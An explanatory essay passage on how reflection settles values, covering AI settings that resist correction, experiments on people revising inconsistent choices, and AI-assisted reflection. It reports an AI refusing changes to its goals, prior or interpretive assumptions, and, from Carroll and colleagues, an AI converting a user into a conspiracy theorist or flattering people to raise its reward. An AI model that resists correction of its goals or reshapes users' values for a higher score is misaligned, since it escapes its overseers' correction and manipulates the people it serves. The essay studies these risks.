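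### Settings that reflection cannot correct

A designer may not be able to rely on a sufficiently intelligent AI to notice and correct bad choices in its procedure, because the AI might want to keep them. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses the title phrase for a setting that an AI would want to keep whichever way someone had first set it.

Goals are the main example. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he would foresee the killings and does not want them now. An AI that wants only paperclips would refuse a pill that made it care about people, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Each would be reasoning correctly by its own standards. But both would have reason to correct a poor understanding of physics, because it could stop them from getting what they want.

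Yudkowsky thinks the same may be true of an AI's decision theory (its rule for choosing actions) and its prior (the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence). An AI with an odd prior would use that prior to judge any proposed replacement, and might see no reason to switch.

The assumptions an AI uses to interpret people could work in a similar way. On the account described earlier, reading is worth 0.8 to the doctor in all and scrolling 0.5, but at bedtime she values reading at only 0.45. One assistant takes her bedtime choice as the measure of what is good for her, so it calculates that she would lose 0.05 every night if her phone were locked. The other treats her choice as impatience, so it calculates that she would lose 0.3 every night if the phone stayed unlocked. If each is sure of its interpretation, neither would agree to adopt the other's.

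In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, Christiano agrees that such settings will not correct themselves, but suggests that designers need not get them all right in advance. They could build an AI that defers to human judgements about its settings, or to the judgements people would reach on reflection. It would start with a temporary decision theory and prior, and replace them if people would endorse something better. He finds this more promising than choosing the right settings at the start, because an AI meant to serve human values must already be able to defer to people about those values. *Indirect decision theory*, another article on the reference site Arbital, similarly proposes leaving some questions about how to choose actions to an AI. It defines the utility of a world as how good a person would judge it to be after idealised reflection.

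An AI that works this way still has to use its temporary settings to predict what people would conclude. If those settings are bad enough, the AI might misjudge the doctor so badly that it never replaces the settings. Christiano is not convinced by the argument that this would lead to catastrophe, partly because he has not seen plausible examples for the kinds of AI he has in mind.

Deference also can't guarantee a single answer, because a person's own reflection could lead to more than one. Once the doctor has settled on either service or enjoyment, she would reject a change to the other. She would reject enjoyment because difficult patients would lose their doctor, and service because the night calls would come back. An AI that deferred to her reflective judgement would respect either answer, but her answer could depend on how her reflection began. The AI could avoid choosing that starting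 point for her by asking her beforehand how she would like to reflect. She would make that decision with her present values, and she might decide that she doesn't want a procedure to settle the matter at all.

### What each procedure takes for granted

All these proposals make some part of reflection more precise, but their designers had to stipulate other parts or leave them for someone else to stipulate.

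| Procedure | What goes in | What comes out | What someone has to stipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reflective equilibrium | Sentences and initial commitments | Principles and commitments that fit together | The list of sentences, how they are linked, and the three weights |
| Indirect normativity | A model of one person's brain | A utility function | Her surroundings and body, her tools, and when she stops |
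| HCH | A person and a question | An answer | The time each copy has, how many it may consult, and what state the person is in |
| MetaEthical.AI | A causal model of a brain and its world | The values her own standards support | How charitably to interpret her, what counts as correct reasoning, and how to describe the world |
| Reflective endorsement | A course of events and a person's later preferences | Permission to act or not | The date T, the measure of dissatisfaction, the tolerance, and limits on influence |

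The stipulations matter only if changing them changes the answer. With formal reflective equilibrium, a researcher can test this by rerunning the program with different weights. Nobody can yet do this with a simulated doctor, but researchers could vary the time, company or arguments they give real people and see whether their conclusions change.

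## What happens to people's values when they do reflect, alone or with an AI?

No experiment can give someone a thousand years to think, but researchers have asked people to reconsider their answers and recorded what changed. These experiments last from a few minutes to a few weeks and mostly concern gambles or imaginary moral dilemmas, which are very different from choosing a career. They do test two hopes behind the formal procedures: that people want to remove their own contradictions, and that incidental factors such as the order of arguments matter less after more thought.

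### Showing people their own contradictions

Economists assume that a rational person's choices follow certain rules, called axioms. Under one axiom, a doctor who picks the clinic from three jobs should still pick it when one of the other two disappears. Another, transitivity, forbids circular preferences like hers among the clinic, the hospital and the research post. People who break an axiom may have made a mistake, or they may not accept the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried to find out which in *When Choices Are Mistakes*.

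Nielsen and Rehbeck first showed six rules to 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that real money might depend on their answer. About 85% let the rule choose. To check that participants weren't simply agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in the opposite of each rule. Under one of these, anybody who prefers A to B and B to C would get C over A. Only about 10% accepted these opposite rules.

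Participants then chose between gambles in questions that had led people to make mistakes in earlier experiments. They broke a rule 30% of the time if they had accepted it and 24% of the time if they had not. That difference could be due to chance, but wanting to follow a rule evidently did not help people follow it. Finally, each participant saw every conflict between her choices and a rule she had accepted. She could change the choices, drop the rule or leave both as they were.

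Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online version with 500 people, using only one rule, independence. Under this rule, someone who prefers the clinic to the hospital should also prefer a coin toss between the clinic and a third job to a coin toss between the hospital and that third job.

| Rule that people accepted and then broke | Changed their choices to fit it | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
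|---|---|---|---|
| The six rules, in the laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their opposites, in the laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| The opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the laboratory, people who resolved a conflict usually sided with the sensible rules over their opposites. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the participants' original choices were mistakes by their own standards. The online results are much less reassuring, because people were as willing to change their choices to fit independence as to fit its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck think online participants paid less attention, and independence is probably the hardest of the six rules to understand. Participants who did badly on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it, while those who did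 well were about equally likely to do either. If independence expressed what everyone wanted deep down, we would expect careful reasoners to side with it at least as often as the others did.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reach a narrower conclusion after reanalysing the original data and running a new experiment with 451 people on the rule about the disappearing job. They confirm that people say they want to follow all six rules, but find that people regard breaking a rule as a mistake only for that one and transitivity. They suggest that people may not recognise that they have broken a more complicated rule, even when someone points it out.

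Tiredness may also affect the conclusions people reach. In a version of the laboratory experiment with more conflicts to review, participants left 33% of the first conflicts unresolved and 65% of the last. A person may therefore stop reflecting because she is tired rather than because she has reached her considered view.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball gave 596 Cornell University students the same hypothetical choice about retirement investments in different forms, such as two 50% chances in a row and a single 25% chance. When a student's answers conflicted, they showed both on screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same in each case. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the process.

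Among students who came twice, inconsistent answers fell from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Students might have picked up the right answer from the way the question was asked, so Benjamin and colleagues tested for this by also inviting them to reconsider pairs of answers that were already consistent. Students changed only 1.9% of those, compared with 46% of the inconsistent ones, so they were not changing answers merely because they had the chance. Throughout, they also resisted one rule, that a choice should not depend on what might have happened but didn't. Students who only wanted to please the researchers would presumably have accepted that rule too.

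Reflection may reveal values these people already had, or lead them to form new ones. Someone who learns that two descriptions refer to the same gamble, and says she wants the same thing in both cases, has corrected a misunderstanding. She probably already wanted to go by the money and the odds. But she could be consistent by keeping either of her two answers, and she may decide which on the spot. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants said that the choices that broke the rule had troubled them most, and that they had changed them all to follow the rule. This participant seems to have had no settled answer beforehand and to have used the rule to make up their mind.

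According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments since 2010 have tested whether people break the axioms of choice under risk by mistake or on purpose.

### Telling people to think harder

Showing people a contradiction gives them something specific to fix. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether a general instruction to reflect, or a career in philosophy, also helps. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

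Each participant judged two ways to save five people from a runaway boxcar. One was to divert it onto a track where it would kill one person. The other was to push a hiker into its path or, in some versions, drop him through a trapdoor. Half the participants saw the diversion first. Participants also chose between rescue plans for a disaster that would otherwise kill hundreds of people. One plan would save a fixed number, and the other might save everybody or nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die. People tend to prefer the certain plan in the first case and the gamble in the second, although only the wording differs.

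Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides, along with other versions and descriptions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The order and wording of the cases affected their judgements as much as those of the other half. Philosophers were as susceptible as other academics, even philosophers who knew the cases well, said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, or considered themselves experts on the subject.

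The order of cases can also affect which principles people accept. In a 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that people who judged the pushing case first were more likely to treat pushing and diverting as morally equivalent. Philosophers who did so then tended to reject the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The effect of order did not appear for every principle, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman call the evidence tentative. If the effect holds, it is a problem for reflective equilibrium, because a person who adjusts her principles to fit her judgements could adopt a principle because of the order in which she saw the cases, and then use it to defend those judgements.

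Fifteen seconds is a very short time to reflect, and the doctor's week might have more effect. The participants also never saw how they would have answered in the other order. An AI could show the doctor that what she said at lunch conflicts with what she did at bedtime, because it has observed both. But it could only predict what she would have concluded if she had heard the arguments in a different order, and she would have to trust the prediction.

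Kumar and Campbell are more optimistic about reasoning from one case to another. They argue that people often change their moral opinions when they notice that they are treating similar cases differently. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* objects that they cite only three papers as evidence that this happens, and that all three are studies of order effects, two of them by Schwitzgebel and Cushman. People in those studies may have been trying to be consistent with their first answer, but that answer depended on which case came first.

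### What people expect from reflection

In 2022, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe surveyed about 1,000 American online workers about moral questions such as abortion, eating meat and closing borders. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change a moral belief in the next ten years. Most of those who did not consider early abortion immoral said they would keep that view even if strong scientific evidence showed that the foetus was conscious. The researchers chose such facts because respondents to earlier versions of the survey said they cared about them, but the researchers may still have missed the facts that would change people's minds.

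The same people were willing to let reflection decide policy. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe described seven ways to settle moral disagreements, including a vote, a debate between well-meaning experts and thinking for a long time. They asked respondents to imagine a future in which everyone was clever, educated and well-intentioned. On average, respondents approved of all seven. When the result was the opposite of their own view on abortion, they still approved of every method except leaving the decision to friends and family.

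Most respondents thought each method would produce results closer to their own view, which may partly explain why they approved. Those who expected this more strongly also tended to approve more. People who disagree about abortion can't all be right about where reflection leads. Approval also depended on who would do the reflecting. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* reports a second survey with questions that the researchers wrote to undermine their own result. Support weakened when, for example, people with moral or political beliefs opposite to the respondent's would make the decisions.

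These questions concerned rules for a whole society. The doctor might accept that a fair debate should settle the law on abortion but still refuse to let it settle what she believes. A later survey came closer to her situation by asking Americans which values an AI assistant should have. *Aligned with who* concludes from the survey that people may be open to AI systems that follow a process for arriving at better values. Being open to such a process is a much weaker commitment than agreeing in advance to accept its conclusions about one's own life.

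### Reflecting with an AI

A language model can ask questions, remember the answers and point out things a person has overlooked. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used one to help people work out what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. The 21 participants, all recruited at a Canadian university, watched a computer-controlled character collect apples on a small grid. It shared the grid with three other characters, each with its own orchard.

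The participant first judges a few examples. The model guesses which features she is using and suggests others she could consider. For instance, if she condemns a character for entering someone else's orchard, the model might ask whether it matters that the character cleared up some rubbish there. She replies, and can start again if her idea of respect has changed. The program then asks her about an example it has trouble classifying. Finally, the model uses the whole conversation to judge new cases on her behalf, serving as her personal reward function.

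After a conversation of about 16 minutes, each participant labelled 50 new scenarios. The personal models reached 68% accuracy on a measure where guessing would score 50%. Models given the participant's comments on the examples, but no reflective conversation, reached 59%. In a second study, nine people decided whom a driverless car should spare in an accident, and the models scored 65% with the conversation and 53% without it. With so few people, the true improvement could be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. A small neural network reached 79%, but it needed 30 labelled examples from each person, while the conversation used six.

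In interviews, several participants said the model's suggestions had made them reconsider what respect meant, while at least one kept their original view. Blair and colleagues see such rethinking as an advantage, because they believe people construct their preferences in unfamiliar situations and reflection helps them do it well. If they are right, the system helped form the values it then measured.

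This makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret, because participants labelled the scenarios after the conversation. If the model persuaded someone that clearing up rubbish was respectful, her labels would reflect this, and a model that had read the conversation would predict them better than one that had not. A system that talked everybody into the same criterion could score very well. Researchers could check for this by asking people to label some scenarios beforehand, or by giving different people different suggestions at random. If the suggestions largely determined what people ended up valuing, the conversation would be a poor way to find out what they had valued before.

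People may be even more open to suggestion about themselves. Some people who chatted with Day changed their view of their own values as soon as they saw the model's description.

### When an AI gains by changing the person

An AI that earns a higher score when people are satisfied has an incentive to favour values that are easier to satisfy, whereas Blair and colleagues had no reason to prefer one definition of respect to another. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this incentive in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which a person's reward function can change, including through the AI's actions.

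In their example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want them, so he scores the first one at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each one at +100. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0 and the AI plans three steps ahead. What it should do depends on whether the theories are scored by Bob's original values or his new ones.

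| Whose scores count | Score for showing him three | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Converts him |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Converts him |
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leaves him alone |

The AI needs no ill will to convert Bob, because a program that searches for the highest total will find that changing him raises it. Recommender systems, which rely on people's reactions in the moment, resemble the first row, and chatbots that learn from people's later ratings resemble the second. Such a chatbot can earn a good rating by flattering people, sounding authoritative or leaving things out. A doctor who finishes a long conversation feeling that she finally understands herself would probably rate it highly, whether or not she is right.

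Going by Bob's original values has problems too. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learns his values, the AI will keep him one, and will try to win him back if he starts to have doubts. Serving people's original values can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

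Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably help either. An AI that looks only one step ahead would not convert Bob if his scores counted at each moment, because the first step loses 100 points. But it would show people clickbait, which scores well at once but disappoints them later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either encourages influence that people might not want or makes the AI too cautious. One objective they designed permits influence only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would be at least as happy with the result as if the AI had done nothing. Under that rule, an assistant could still teach or counsel someone whose earlier and later selves would both approve. The AI could not act in Bob's case, because his two selves want opposite things.

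### Insight and manipulation

We can't conclude from Bob's scores alone that the AI has wronged him. Suppose the AI encourages the doctor to try village practice. She hates the first year but comes to love the work, and by her new standards would never go back. Her scores could be the same as Bob's. Carroll and colleagues note of their own example that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

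It is easier to tell insight from manipulation when the question has an independent answer. If a gifted speaker convinces the doctor that two and two make five, he has misled her, even if she is glad to have been convinced. But she has no such answer to check him against if he convinces her that purpose matters more than happiness.

One possible test is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If a speaker could have used the same charm to convince a listener of the opposite, her agreement is weak evidence of her values and stronger evidence of his charm. Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment roughly tests this, because some laboratory participants accepted both a rule and its opposite. When their choices broke the sensible rule, they changed those choices to fit it in 40% of cases, compared with only 19% for the opposite rule. The content therefore made a difference in the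 laboratory, but it made almost none for the independence rule in the online experiment.

Developers could test an assistant in a similar way. Suppose 200 doctors can't decide between a clinic and a hospital. Half talk to an assistant told to argue for the clinic, and half to one told to argue for the hospital. If 80% of each group choose the option their assistant argued for, a doctor's choice of the clinic mainly shows that the assistant is persuasive. If 80% of the first group choose the clinic but only 30% of the second choose the hospital, something about the clinic itself seems to appeal to the doctors.

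An influence can fail the test even though nobody minds it. People grow attached to the town and family they happen to have, and would have grown attached to different ones. The doctor would probably have loved whichever sister she grew up with, but this does not make her love a product of manipulation. The 200 doctors might also all have heard excellent reasons. If 80% agreed with whichever assistant they had, it could be because both lives have a lot to offer and the doctors had no settled preference between them.

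The test can also miss manipulation, because some messages work only because of what they say. The novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists might pass, since the same author might not be able to write one that turned egoists into altruists. A machine that gave people intense bliss and left them believing that nothing else is worth having would also pass if it couldn't make them believe anything else. Its users may have learned how good an experience can be, or they may have become addicted, and they would describe it as a discovery in both cases.

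The test works better for facts than for values. A method that can make people believe anything is a bad guide to the truth, but there may be no independent truth about a person's values. An assistant can still avoid lying to the doctor, hiding relevant facts or profiting from her answer. These precautions rule out much manipulation, but they might not rule out the egoist novel, which contains no lies and whose author may not care how many copies it sells.

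### Which values settle down?

The best evidence that reflection leads people towards a stable answer comes from choices about gambles. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the random variation in students' choices fell by 70% between their first answers and the end of their second visit. They found no sign that students became more or less willing to take risks on average, although that estimate is imprecise. The students seem to have become less erratic without the procedure pushing them all in one direction, as one would hope if reflection were removing errors. However, they assume in the calculation that each student has a consistent underlying attitude to risk, so the result can't show that one exists.

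People agreed much less about what counts as respect. Blair and colleagues identified 12 features participants used to judge it. One person considered only whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. Only one pair of participants used the same set. A neural network trained on everybody's answers together did no better than guessing. Participants agreed more about the driverless car, where eight of the nine wanted to minimise deaths. These differences remained after reflection, but without labels from before the conversation, we can't tell whether reflection widened or narrowed them.

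People can differ from one another and still each have definite values. To test whether reflection would lead one person to one answer, researchers would ideally have the same person reflect several times with no memory of the earlier attempts. The closest they can come is to randomly assign similar people to different versions of the exercise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did this by varying the order of their cases, and the order still affected people's answers. However, nobody in these experiments spent months on a question about their own life.

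The kind of question people reflect on probably matters more than how long they spend on it. The students who revised their gambles could see that two descriptions meant the same thing, and most of them cared about the money and the odds, however they were worded. The doctor may make similar progress when she notices that her sister's messages take up half of what she had been calling wasted time. But when she weighs purpose against happiness, she has no second description of the same thing to compare. That question is more like deciding what counts as respect, a question on which some people changed their answer after a 16-minute conversation with a language model.
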